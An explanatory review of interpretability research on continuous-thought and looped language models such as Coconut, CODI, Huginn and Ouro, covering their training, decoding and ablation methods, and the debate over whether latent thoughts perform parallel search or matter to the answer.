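# What interpretability research has found inside continuous-thought and recurrent-depth language models

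## What are continuous-thought and recurrent-depth models, and how are they examined?

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model carries in hidden vectors and never writes out as text. Most models that reason before answering write a chain of thought, a series of sentences or equations that leads to the answer and that a person can read. Two families of models do part of this reasoning in hidden vectors instead. A continuous-thought model uses the hidden vector it has just computed as its next input, where an ordinary model would use a word. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped model, applies the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token.

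Much of the appeal of these models is speed. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, the best-known continuous-thought model. It took 0.09 seconds per arithmetic problem, compared with 0.26 seconds for the same base model with a written chain of thought. But these models don't leave a readable record of their reasoning. Interpretability researchers try to make up for this by decoding the vectors, tracking how they change, and altering them to see whether the answer changes too.

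### From words to hidden states and back

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, an operation known as attention lets every position draw on the positions before it, and a second operation transforms each vector separately. The vector that the model holds for a given token at a given depth is a hidden state. If $E_t$ is the list of embeddings up to position $t$, $H_t$ the list of last-layer hidden states and $h_t$ the final entry in it, then

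$$H_t = \text{Transformer}(E_t), \qquad p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t).$$

The output layer is the matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $W$ by $h_t$ gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts again with the new token's embedding.

The number of layers in a model limits how many successive steps it can compute for one token. GPT-2 Small, the model used in many of the experiments, has twelve layers, and some problems need more dependent steps than that. In one example from Hao and colleagues, John cuts his grass whenever it has grown from 2 inches to 4, it grows half an inch a month, and each cut costs $100. Calculating his yearly bill takes four equations: 4−2=2, 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3 and 100×3=300. If a model writes down the first equation,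 the result becomes input to the first layer, and the model can use all its layers again for the second equation. Theorists say this increases the model's effective depth.

In a standard transformer, the written token is also the only information that passes from the top layer back to the bottom. Later positions can attend to earlier hidden states, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. At every step, the model therefore reduces a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small) to a single choice from the vocabulary. Continuous-thought and recurrent-depth models both send a whole vector back instead, but they send it to different places.

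### Continuous thoughts: Coconut and CODI

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give one update rule that covers both of the continuous-thought models that researchers have studied most. Let $x$ be the prompt, $E(x)$ its embeddings and $F_\theta$ the transformer. At latent step $t$,

$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

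The model reads the prompt and the thoughts so far, takes the last-layer hidden state at the final position, passes it through a function $g$, and uses the result as the next input. In Coconut, $g$ is the identity function, so the next input is the hidden state itself, after the usual final normalisation. In CODI, $g$ is a small trained two-layer network. Special tokens mark the start and end of the latent thoughts, and the model then returns to ordinary text. Experimenters usually fix the number of thoughts in advance. Hao and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide when to stop, which worked about as well, but they kept the constant length because it was simpler.

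Each thought in a continuous-thought model occupies its own position in the sequence, so every later position can attend to it. For this reason, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) calls these models "width-based" and looped models "depth-based".

The hard part is training, because nobody knows what a good thought vector looks like and there is nothing to copy. Hao and colleagues solve this in stages. They begin with a model that writes complete chains of thought. At stage $k$ they delete the first $k$ written steps and put $k \times c$ continuous thoughts in their place, where $c$ is the number of thoughts per step. The model must then predict the text that remains. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) expresses the loss at stage $k$, for a chain of $M$ written steps $S$, as

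$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta\big(S^{(k+1 \ldots M)} \mid h_k, x\big)\big].$$

By the last stage, no written steps remain. Hao and colleagues ended with six thoughts on both arithmetic and logic puzzles. They used two thoughts per step on arithmetic, and one per step over six stages on logic puzzles.

As Hao and colleagues point out, this loss favours any latent thought that helps the model predict the remaining text, and doesn't require the thought to compress the deleted steps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits* nevertheless describes the procedure as learning to compress those steps into a latent state. Encoding the deleted step in recognisable form is one way to lower the loss, but a vector with no counterpart in words might also lower it. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two a trained model uses.

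The improvement in accuracy depends mostly on the training stages, at least in arithmetic. GPT-2 solves 34.1% of the problems when trained in stages, but only 14.4% when trained from the start with all its continuous thoughts in place and no written steps. A model that answers at once solves slightly more, 16.5%. The gains were smaller for bigger models, from 26.0% to 31.7% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 42.2% to 43.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

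Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, drop the stages and use self-distillation, in which one network plays both teacher and student. In the teacher task it learns to write the chain of thought and the answer. In the student task it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A third term in the loss ties the two together at one token, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer begins:

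$$\text{loss} = a L_T + b L_S + c D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \big|\, \text{sg}[u_l] - v_l \,\big|.$$

Here $L_T$ and $L_S$ are the prediction errors on the teacher's and the student's tasks, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed weights. The tying term $D$ compares the teacher's hidden state $u_l$ with the student's hidden state $v_l$ at each of the $M$ layers, and "sg" (stop gradient) means that $D$ adjusts only the student's states. At the colon, the teacher has attended to every written step, so its hidden states there reflect the whole chain. The student must produce similar states from its thoughts.

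Without the tying term, accuracy on GPT-2 falls from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also had to remove the last written step from the teacher's text. If that step is left in, the teacher can copy its result into the answer, so the teacher's states at the colon carry little of the reasoning and the student's accuracy drops to 31.7%. The full method comes close to a written chain of thought on GPT-2 (43.7% against 44.1%) but trails it on Llama-3.2-1B (55.6% against 61.6%). As in Coconut, individual thoughts have no training targets of their own.

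### Looped layers: Huginn and Ouro

Looped models leave the sequence alone and extend the computation at each position. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a model of 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. It has three parts. A prelude $P$ of two layers encodes the prompt, a core block $R$ of four layers runs repeatedly, and a coda $C$ of two layers turns the final state into word probabilities. For $r$ loops,

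$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

These equations are unusual in two ways. The initial state $s_0$ is random noise and contains nothing about the prompt. The encoded prompt $e$ also enters again at every loop, which researchers call input injection. The core block joins $e$ to the current state, and a matrix maps the doubled vector back to its normal size. Geiping and colleagues compare the design to gradient descent, which starts from an arbitrary guess and improves it using the same data at every step. They wanted the end state to depend on the prompt and not on the starting noise. Measurements of how the hidden state changes from loop to loop test whether it does.

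Training used a random number of loops, averaging 32 and occasionally much higher, so that Huginn would work at different depths after training. To save memory, training backpropagated gradients through only the last eight loops. Four of Huginn's eight physical layers are looped, so at 32 loops it applies 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence.

Ouro is plainer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built it by repeating an entire stack of layers $\mathcal{M}^L$ between the embedding and the output layer:

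$$F^{(t)} = \text{lmhead} \circ \underbrace{\mathcal{M}^L \circ \cdots \circ \mathcal{M}^L}_{t \text{ times}} \circ \text{emb}.$$

Both models take in the prompt's embeddings only once, and they have no separate prelude or coda and no random start. The larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, and the smaller has 1.4 billion and 24. Both were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and run four loops. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops but cut them to four when the loss became unstable. They built the 48-layer stack by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller one.

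The training of Ouro differs from Huginn's in a way that affects every attempt to decode it. After each loop the output layer makes a prediction, and a small exit gate estimates the probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there. The chance of stopping at loop $t$ is $p(t) = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t}(1-\lambda_j)$, with whatever probability is left over going to the last loop. If $\ell^{(t)}$ is the prediction error after loop $t$, the loss for one token is

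$$\sum_{t} p(t)\, \ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p).$$

The entropy term $H(p)$ rewards a spread of stopping points, because the gate drifts towards always using the last loop without this term. Ouro's output layer is trained to decode the hidden state at the end of every loop, since every loop's prediction counts towards the loss. Huginn's training scored only the prediction after the final loop of each run. Because run lengths were random, the coda received states from many different depths during training, but Huginn's output layer was never trained to decode those states without the coda. Neither model was trained to produce decodable states partway through a loop.

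| Model | Parameters | What repeats | Repeats | What the training scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 124M (GPT-2); also 3B and 8B (Llama) | Whole network, once per thought | 6 thoughts in the main set-ups | Text after the thoughts |
| CODI | 124M (GPT-2); 1B (Llama) | Whole network, once per thought | 6 thoughts | Answer text, and a match with the teacher's states at one token |
| Huginn | 3.5B | 4 core layers out of 8 | Random in training, mean 32 | Next token after the final loop |
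| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4B | All 24 layers | 4 loops | Next token after every loop |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6B | All 48 layers | 4 loops | Next token after every loop |

Coconut and CODI start from language models that are already trained, and learn their latent steps from written solutions to particular tasks. Huginn and Ouro loop from the start of their training, on general text and code, and this training doesn't assign loops to particular reasoning steps. Looped models can also write out their reasoning. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro on about 8.3 million reasoning examples to produce "Thinking" versions, which write a chain of thought and loop for every token of it.

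### The test problems

Three datasets recur in the work on Coconut and CODI. GSM8k-Aug, a set of school arithmetic problems, comes from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes it as the training set of the older GSM8k, expanded to 385,000 examples with the help of GPT-4, with the worked solutions reduced to equations. In one test problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference solution for her total time is 10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70. Such problems suit interpretability work because each step has a specific number that researchers can look for.

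PrOntoQA and ProsQA test logic with invented words, so general knowledge doesn't help. A PrOntoQA problem lists rules such as "every lorpus is floral" and places an individual in one or more categories, and the solver must judge whether a statement about that individual is true. In ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues designed, questions take the form "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The rules form a network of one-way links, with an average of 23 nodes and 36 links. The right answer is the category that can be reached from Tom, by a path that averages 3.8 links. Hao and colleagues included many paths that lead away from the answer, because a solver that commits early to one branch may then end up in the wrong place. Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, against 77.5% for a written chain of thought, and this result prompted the claim that one continuous thought can hold several search branches at once.

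A high score on the two logic tasks, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, is weak evidence of step-by-step reasoning, latent or written. Both tasks offer two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-2 trained to answer immediately, with neither kind of reasoning, scores 93.8% on PrOntoQA and 76.7% on ProsQA, but only 16.5% on the arithmetic set.

### Reading hidden states and altering them

The most common reading tool is the logit lens, or vocabulary projection. A researcher takes an intermediate hidden state $h$ and passes it through the model's own output layer, as though the model were about to produce a word:

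$$p_{\text{lens}}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\, \text{norm}(h)\big),$$

where "norm" is the normalisation that the model applies before its output layer. The result is a ranking of the vocabulary, of which researchers usually inspect the top five or ten entries. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied it to a GPT-2 Coconut model working on Carmen's puzzles, the second thought gave "30" as its strongest word and the fifth gave "40". For Huginn there is a variant, the coda lens, which sends the state through the coda first. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) uses both.

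Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the logit lens shows only what fits in a single token and misses information along directions unrelated to any word. So a blank or garbled reading does not mean that the vector contains no information.

Researchers can examine those other directions with a probe, a small classifier trained on many hidden states to predict some quantity, such as an intermediate result or the distance to a goal. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes $\text{softmax}(Uh + b)$, with $U$ and $b$ learned from labelled examples. Because the probe learns which directions to use, its success shows only that the quantity can be recovered from the vector, perhaps because it correlates with something else there. The model itself may never use the quantity.

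To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they remove or overwrite part of the hidden state and check the output. Skipping the thoughts altogether removes both their content and the extra passes through the network. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each thought with the average thought for its position, which keeps the extra positions but erases whatever was specific to the problem. If the model remains as accurate after that replacement, it did not need problem-specific content from its thoughts.

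Activation patching is the more targeted test. It takes three runs. The clean run processes one problem, and the corrupted run processes another with a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that the experimenter copies in a hidden state from the clean run at a chosen layer and position. If the output moves towards the clean answer, that hidden state carries information that can steer the result. Aswal and colleagues measure the movement as

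$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $\overline{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence of a run's word probabilities from those of the clean run. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restores the clean output, 0 means that it makes no difference, and a negative value means that it makes matters worse.

### Three grades of evidence

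These tools support claims of different strength, and disputes in this field are often about which claim an experiment supports. The weakest claim is that information is decodable, meaning that a logit lens or a probe can recover it from somewhere in the hidden states, as with Carmen's 30 and 40.

A stronger claim is that the information appears at the right step, when a step-by-step solution would need it. Aswal and colleagues use a strict test of this: the first thought must match the first written step, the second thought the second step, and so on. The Carmen example fails this test if only the strongest words count, because 30 appears in the second thought and 40 in the fifth. But the numbers appear in the right order, and Coconut's arithmetic training allotted two thoughts to each step, so the example would do better under a looser criterion. Results on step tracking depend heavily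 on which words count and how thoughts are matched to steps.

Neither of these observations shows that the model relies on what the researcher found. The strongest claim is the causal one that changing the information changes the answer, ideally in the way the proposed explanation predicts. If a thought holds the 30 minutes spent on crosswords, then overwriting it with the equivalent from a problem with four crosswords should move the answer from 70 towards 80.

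Comparison models help test all three claims. One of them, pause-as-thought, goes through the same staged training as Coconut but uses learned filler tokens in place of the continuous thoughts, so its hidden states are never fed back as inputs. If a pattern also appears in this model, feeding hidden states back cannot be its cause.

Causal tests can also be ambiguous, because a network may have several routes to the same answer. Removing the thoughts can leave the output unchanged even though they influence it when present. Aswal and colleagues therefore combine ablation with patching to estimate how much a thought influences the output.

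## Do trained language models search several branches in parallel?

The first evidence that a trained language model might search several branches in parallel came from Coconut. Hao and colleagues stopped Coconut's latent reasoning early on ProsQA and examined what it would write next. They interpreted the result as breadth-first search, which visits every node one link from the start, then every node two links away, and so on. The nodes that such a search has reached at its latest step form its frontier.

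### Coconut's search tree

Because Coconut learns in stages, it can switch to text after any number of thoughts. Hao and colleagues placed the end-of-thought marker after $k$ thoughts, with $k$ running from 0 to 6 and the weights unchanged, and the model was then supposed to write the remaining steps. They recorded the probability of the first category name it would write. An invented name such as "lempus" spans several tokens, so they multiplied the token probabilities:

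$$p(\text{concept}) = \prod_i p(\text{tok}_i \mid \text{context}, \text{tok}_{<i}).$$

In Hao and colleagues' worked example, Alex belongs directly to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, lempus had the highest probability, 0.33. After two thoughts, rorpus, which follows from grimpus, had the highest, 0.87. A greedy search would have continued from lempus. Hao and colleagues concluded that the model had kept several options open, and they treated the probabilities as an implicit value function, an estimate of each category's chance of leading to the right answer.

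Hao and colleagues also measured the combined probability of the top one, two and three candidates across the test set. After the first thought, the three totals were well apart, which means the second and third candidates held substantial probability. The gaps narrowed after the second thought. They also compared the model's estimate of a node's value with the node's distance from a dead end in the graph. The model clearly separated nodes that lead to the target from nodes that don't when they were close to a dead end, but its estimates were ambiguous further away. Hao and colleagues argued that latent reasoning helps with planning because the model can delay its choice until the choice is easier.

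### Search or uncertainty?

A model that writes its reasoning also spreads probability over several possible words before it picks one. The 0.33 for lempus could therefore mean either that the thought contains four nodes, all of which the next thought will extend, or that the model will follow a single node but has not yet determined which. Both readings fit the narrowing after the second thought and the effect of distance, since any solver becomes more certain as it nears the end.

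The switch from lempus to rorpus is also not conclusive evidence that the model searches branches in parallel. The second thought can attend to the entire prompt, so the model could have found rorpus from the prompt even if the first thought held no record of grimpus.

If a model searches branches in parallel, wrong candidates should be present together in its state, and their children should appear at the next step. Deleting one branch from a thought should remove that branch's descendants without affecting the other branches. The model should also need its thoughts, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Coconut gives nearly the same ProsQA answers without any. They allow that it might still search when it has thoughts available, or while it processes the prompt.

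Aswal and colleagues repeated the original measurement with comparison models. Two models without latent training never formed a frontier, and the one trained on written chains concentrated its probability early and did worse as depth increased. Latent training therefore affects the pattern. But if feeding thoughts back drives the search, Coconut should also show the pattern more strongly than pause-as-thought, which lacks this feedback. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the pattern alone is not enough to identify the mechanism.

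### Coconut after pretraining and from scratch

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports the most systematic test so far. It compares three regimes: an off-the-shelf model whose thoughts are mixtures of word embeddings, a pretrained model fine-tuned with Coconut, and small transformers trained from scratch to use continuous thoughts. The paper defines superposition as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations. Simple uncertainty about how to continue would also meet that definition, so evidence for search has to come from how the distribution changes between steps and whether the model's performance depends on its thoughts.

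The fine-tuning experiments trained GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on ProsQA. The analysis of GPT-2 applied the logit lens at each reasoning position and kept only the probabilities of names in the problem's graph. It sorted these names into the correct next node, wrong neighbours, the final target, and all other names.

In GPT-2 with a written chain of thought, the correct next node dominated the early steps and the target dominated the last, as expected. In Coconut, the target dominated from the first position onwards, with no progression through the graph. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in each of the four models. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer that the model takes a shortcut, finding the answer in a single pass over the question and copying it through the thoughts.

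This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Hao and colleagues' measurements. They looked at the word Coconut would write after its thoughts, at a point where it had been trained to write an intermediate step, while Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked at the thoughts themselves. A model that already has the answer might still spread its probability over several candidates when it has to write an intermediate node, and that spread would look like a search tree.

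The exception was 17 of 500 test problems, which Coconut got right with its thoughts and wrong without them. On these problems, the target held only about 25–35% of the probability, and nodes unrelated to the current step held about 70%. The thoughts may help Coconut solve these problems, but the probabilities don't resemble an orderly expansion of neighbours.

The models trained from scratch behaved differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-symbol vocabulary. In two-layer models, the correct next node had the highest probability at intermediate steps, but wrong neighbours kept considerable probability, and the target did not become the most probable node early. The models also relied on their thoughts, to an extent that varied with depth. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs for models 768 numbers wide.

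| Layers | With thoughts | Without thoughts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 30.9% | 65.1 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 33.2% | 63.7 |
| 8 | 83.4% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| 12 | 71.7% | 54.4% | 17.3 |

These averages qualify Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' main conclusion that greater depth does not bring the shortcut back. That conclusion relies on single runs, in which the 12-layer model fell from 91.2% to 34.1% without its thoughts. Across three runs, the deeper models depend on their thoughts much less, and the 12-layer result varies widely. The readings are consistent with the averages, since the target appears early in 8- and 12-layer models, without any tracking of intermediate nodes. The good evidence for superposition is therefore limited to models with two or four layers.

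Even there, the drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. The two-layer models average 30.9% without thoughts, which is worse than guessing, possibly because they were trained to output the $i$-th node on the path after $i$ thoughts. With no thoughts, a model may output a node near the start of the path, and part of the drop would then reflect a change in which node it was trained to output.

The models trained from scratch also differ from fine-tuned Coconut in vocabulary, training scheme and often depth, not only in pretraining. Some of the from-scratch models learned to write out their reasoning before switching to continuous thoughts, and they also kept several candidates, so learning to predict the next token does not by itself rule out superposition.

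Width had a clearer effect. At about 15 million parameters, a two-layer model 768 numbers wide scored 96.0%, while a 12-layer model 320 wide scored 72.4%. Among two-layer models, accuracy rose from 67.1% at a width of 128 to 91.6% at 384. In models 64 wide or narrower, extra layers never raised accuracy above 68.3%. These results are consistent with a thought needing room for many nodes, though a wider network also has more capacity for other strategies.

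### Thoughts made from mixtures of words

Continuous thoughts can also be built without training. *Soft Thinking* (2025) introduced a method that takes the model's probabilities for the next word and feeds back the corresponding average of word embeddings:

$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_{k} p_{t,k}\, e_k,$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of word $k$ at step $t$ and $e_k$ is its embedding. The input now contains several candidates by construction. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which adds reinforcement learning to the method, describes it as implicit exploration of many reasoning paths in parallel. But a mixed input leads to parallel reasoning only if the model continues from more than one of its ingredients.

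Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, using nearly a million reasoning steps from competition mathematics. At selected steps they ran the model on the full mixture, on its top word alone and on its second word alone. They compared the predictions by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence between the mixture and the top word clustered around zero, while the divergence between the mixture and the second word was often close to its maximum.

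Even a model that can follow two threads could produce this result if the mixture is lopsided, and most mixtures are. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that mixtures in QwQ-32B had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about that of a mixture of 96% one word and 4% another. Many of the mixed words were also alternatives in punctuation or formatting, which had no bearing on the choice of reasoning path.

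Wu and colleagues therefore made more balanced mixtures. They chose points where the two leading words led to different continuations, weighted the words 0.6 and 0.4, and followed both continuations through the layers with the logit lens. Both strengthened in the first two or three layers, then the first word's continuation came to dominate and the second's weakened. The model briefly processed both continuations but dropped one before the end of a single pass.

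Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested mixtures that gave the top 3, 10 or 15 words equal weight. By the middle layers, the hidden states still closely resembled those produced by the top word alone. Since the weights no longer favoured that word, the preference presumably came from the preceding text. They also fed mixtures of random words to checkpoints of Pythia-1B saved throughout its training. The output entropy was high at early checkpoints and fell as training went on. They take this as evidence that next-token training teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers.

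Early commitment can reduce accuracy. Each confident choice shapes the next mixture, so Soft Thinking tends to follow the path of greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word. Across eight benchmarks, QwQ-32B averaged 80.1% with Soft Thinking and 82.4% with ordinary random sampling. Wu and colleagues improved Soft Thinking by adding random noise to the mixing weights. The noise lets separate runs take different paths, which differs from a single run following several paths at once.

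The models above had never seen a mixture in training, a limitation that *Soft Thinking* acknowledges. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, train the model to use mixtures. Their method, Latent-SFT, restricts each thought to a weighted sum of word embeddings, which makes it a superposition in vocabulary space. An encoder reads a written solution segment by segment and converts its hidden state after each segment into a distribution over words. Training requires the resulting mixture to contain enough information to decode the following segments and the answer. The language model then learns to generate these distributions itself, with noise added to the targets so that it doesn't memorise them.

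Deng and colleagues report better results than fine-tuning on written reasoning across six mathematical benchmarks, with chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. They also claim that the latent chain combines several reasoning paths and doesn't just compress one. High entropy alone could not establish this, because each training target comes from one written solution, and a thought that summarises several words of that solution would also spread its weight over several words. Supporting the claim requires showing that the mixture contains steps from alternative solutions and that the model uses them.

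### Branching in arithmetic

ProsQA is a poor test for search if a model can answer its questions without using latent thoughts. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) moved the test to school arithmetic, where Coconut relies more on its thoughts. They first had to fix a problem in standard Coconut. When they shortened its latent reasoning, it often answered immediately instead of writing out the remaining steps. Mixing examples from earlier training stages into later ones corrected this and raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k-Aug from 34.1% to 41.1%.

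Cui and colleagues then ran the repaired model for one to five latent thoughts, switched it to text, and sampled 100 continuations from each starting point. For comparison, they also sampled continuations after the same number of fixed written steps. The model produced an average of 18.8 different next steps after one latent thought, compared with 3.7 after one written step. The average rose to 20.4 after two latent thoughts and fell to 15.8 after five. They argue that a true breadth-first search would keep accumulating possibilities, and they interpret the decline as pruning.

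The comparison favours latent reasoning because a written prefix has already committed the model to particular equations. A vague thought can also produce varied answers as easily as one that contains several good partial solutions. The sampled answers give some support to both possibilities, since the model reached a correct answer on more problems after a latent thought but did not reliably produce it most often. After one thought, at least one of the 100 samples was correct for 82.3% of problems, compared with 62.2% after one written step. The most common answer was correct about 44% of the time in both cases. After five steps, it was correct 43.6% of the time with writing and 39.4% with latent thoughts.

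Cui and colleagues also argue that supervising each thought more closely during training discourages shortcuts but leaves less room for alternatives. With GPT-2, Coconut gave an average of 15.8 different final answers per problem, while CoLaR, which trains its latent states to match compressed representations of the written tokens, gave 3.2. The pattern is weaker with Llama-3.2-1B, where CoLaR gave 7.6 answers, slightly more than the loosely supervised CODI at 6.4.

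*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Suleymanzade and colleagues in which neither Coconut nor CODI benefited from extra correct solutions to the same problems. A model that can hold several paths might be expected to benefit, so this is evidence against parallel paths, but it is indirect because a model could fail to learn from the extra solutions for other reasons.

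### The case for parallel search

Defenders of parallel search can argue that most of the negative results come from models whose training did little to encourage search. Fine-tuned GPT-2 can solve ProsQA by a shortcut, so it can reach the same loss without learning to track several branches. Off-the-shelf models were trained only to continue from one word at a time. The shallow models trained from scratch kept several candidates on a task where they depended on their thoughts, so the representation is at least learnable. The shortcut may also be avoidable, since Cui and colleagues found that their revised training, which included a small change to the supervision, reduced it on ProsQA.

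Two papers also offer theoretical support for parallel search. *MUX* (2026) proposes continuous tokens that each combine several written ones, and proves that a sequence of them can represent the frontier at every step of a breadth-first search. The written reasoning used to build these tokens only has to list each frontier's nodes, in any order. The proof shows that suitable tokens exist, but not that a given training run will find them. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* argues that written reasoning pushes a model towards overconfident choices and that latent training counteracts this. However, the paper measures exploration by how evenly a model spreads its next-step probabilities, and an even spread could reflect either search or uncertainty. Fine-tuned Coconut also contradicts the paper's prediction, because the model's thoughts favour the target from the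 start.

Another reply is that researchers may be looking for superposition in the wrong form. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that useful parallel exploration would involve whole strategies, which need not correspond to individual words. The logit lens could miss this kind of exploration. The reply is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it can no longer rely on the main evidence for the original claim, which consisted of probabilities over words.

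Harder tasks and models trained from scratch are therefore the most promising places to look for parallel search, though training from scratch has better support. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues doubt that larger models or harder benchmarks would be enough without a change in training. The arithmetic results support that doubt, because Coconut needs its thoughts for arithmetic and its range of next steps still does not keep growing. There is positive evidence for training from scratch, but only from small networks on one synthetic task. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed all the thoughts from those networks at once. A more direct test of whether the network is searching would remove a single wrong neighbour from one thought and check whether its children disappear from the next.

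## Does the answer depend on the continuous thoughts?

Coconut and CODI solve logic puzzles about as well without their continuous thoughts as with them, but they usually need the thoughts for arithmetic. Researchers tested this by cutting the thoughts short, overwriting them and swapping them between problems, but they disagree about what the results mean. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, call the thoughts "uninterpretable placeholders". Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, call them "steerable, semantic reasoning blueprints". The two groups used different tasks and edits, and whether an edit changes an answer can have little to do with reasoning.

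### Ways to interfere with a thought

Early stopping is the simplest intervention. The experimenter inserts the end-of-thought marker after $k$ thoughts instead of the usual six, and the model then answers. At $k=0$, the model answers without any continuous thoughts. If the answer is the same for every $k$, the model did not need the thoughts to reach it. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because stopping early also removes passes through the network and changes the format the model was trained on.

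Overwriting keeps all six positions in place. The experimenter replaces the thought $h_t$ with another vector $\tilde{h}_t$ and lets the model compute the later thoughts and the answer from the altered one. The usual replacements are

$$\tilde{h}_t = 0, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = \mu_t, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = h_t + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = h_t(x').$$

Replacing a thought with a zero vector erases all its information, while replacing it with the average thought $\mu_t$ for that step erases only what was specific to the problem. Random noise $\varepsilon$ at scale $\sigma$ tests how precise the vector has to be. Substituting $h_t(x')$, the thought from a different problem $x'$, gives the model intact information about the wrong problem. If the model relies on its thoughts, its answer should shift towards the answer to $x'$.

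Steering shifts a thought slightly in a chosen direction, $\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \epsilon v$, where $v$ might point towards a particular answer or away from a concept such as harmfulness. If the output changes as predicted, the thought can affect the output, but the unedited thought may still have contributed nothing to the original output.

All of these edits can give the model an input unlike anything in its training. No ordinary thought is all zeros, and an average of many thoughts may resemble none of them. Even a swapped thought, which the model did produce, was produced for a different question. Accuracy may therefore fall because the input is unfamiliar, not because information is missing. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, acknowledge this problem in their experiments, which mostly use zeros. They compared six replacements on a 1-billion-parameter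 CODI model and found that the same steps stood out as sensitive, although weaker and noisier edits changed fewer answers. The results are therefore more reliable for the relative importance of the steps than for the size of the effect.

The same problem makes negative results more convincing. If a model gives the same answers after an edit that should confuse it, it almost certainly did not need the original thoughts to reach those answers. As with any removal test, though, the thoughts could still have influenced the model when they were present.

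### Logic puzzles without thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the most detailed early-stopping test. They fine-tuned Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B on three datasets, stopped each model after zero to five thoughts, and compared its answers with those it gave after six. For each problem, they recorded how much of the reasoning the model had to complete before its answer stopped changing. They ran the same test on models with written chains of thought by removing whole steps. The table gives the average share of the reasoning each model needed.

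| Dataset | Base model | Written chain | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | GPT-2 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| PrOntoQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| ProsQA | GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GSM8k-Aug | GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GSM8k-Aug | Llama-3.2-1B | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |

On the two logic datasets, models with written chains needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning to settle on their final answers, while the latent models rarely needed any. On ProsQA, a Coconut model settled on its answer before the first thought on nearly every problem. Coincidence can't explain this, because a guess between two options would match the final answer only half the time.

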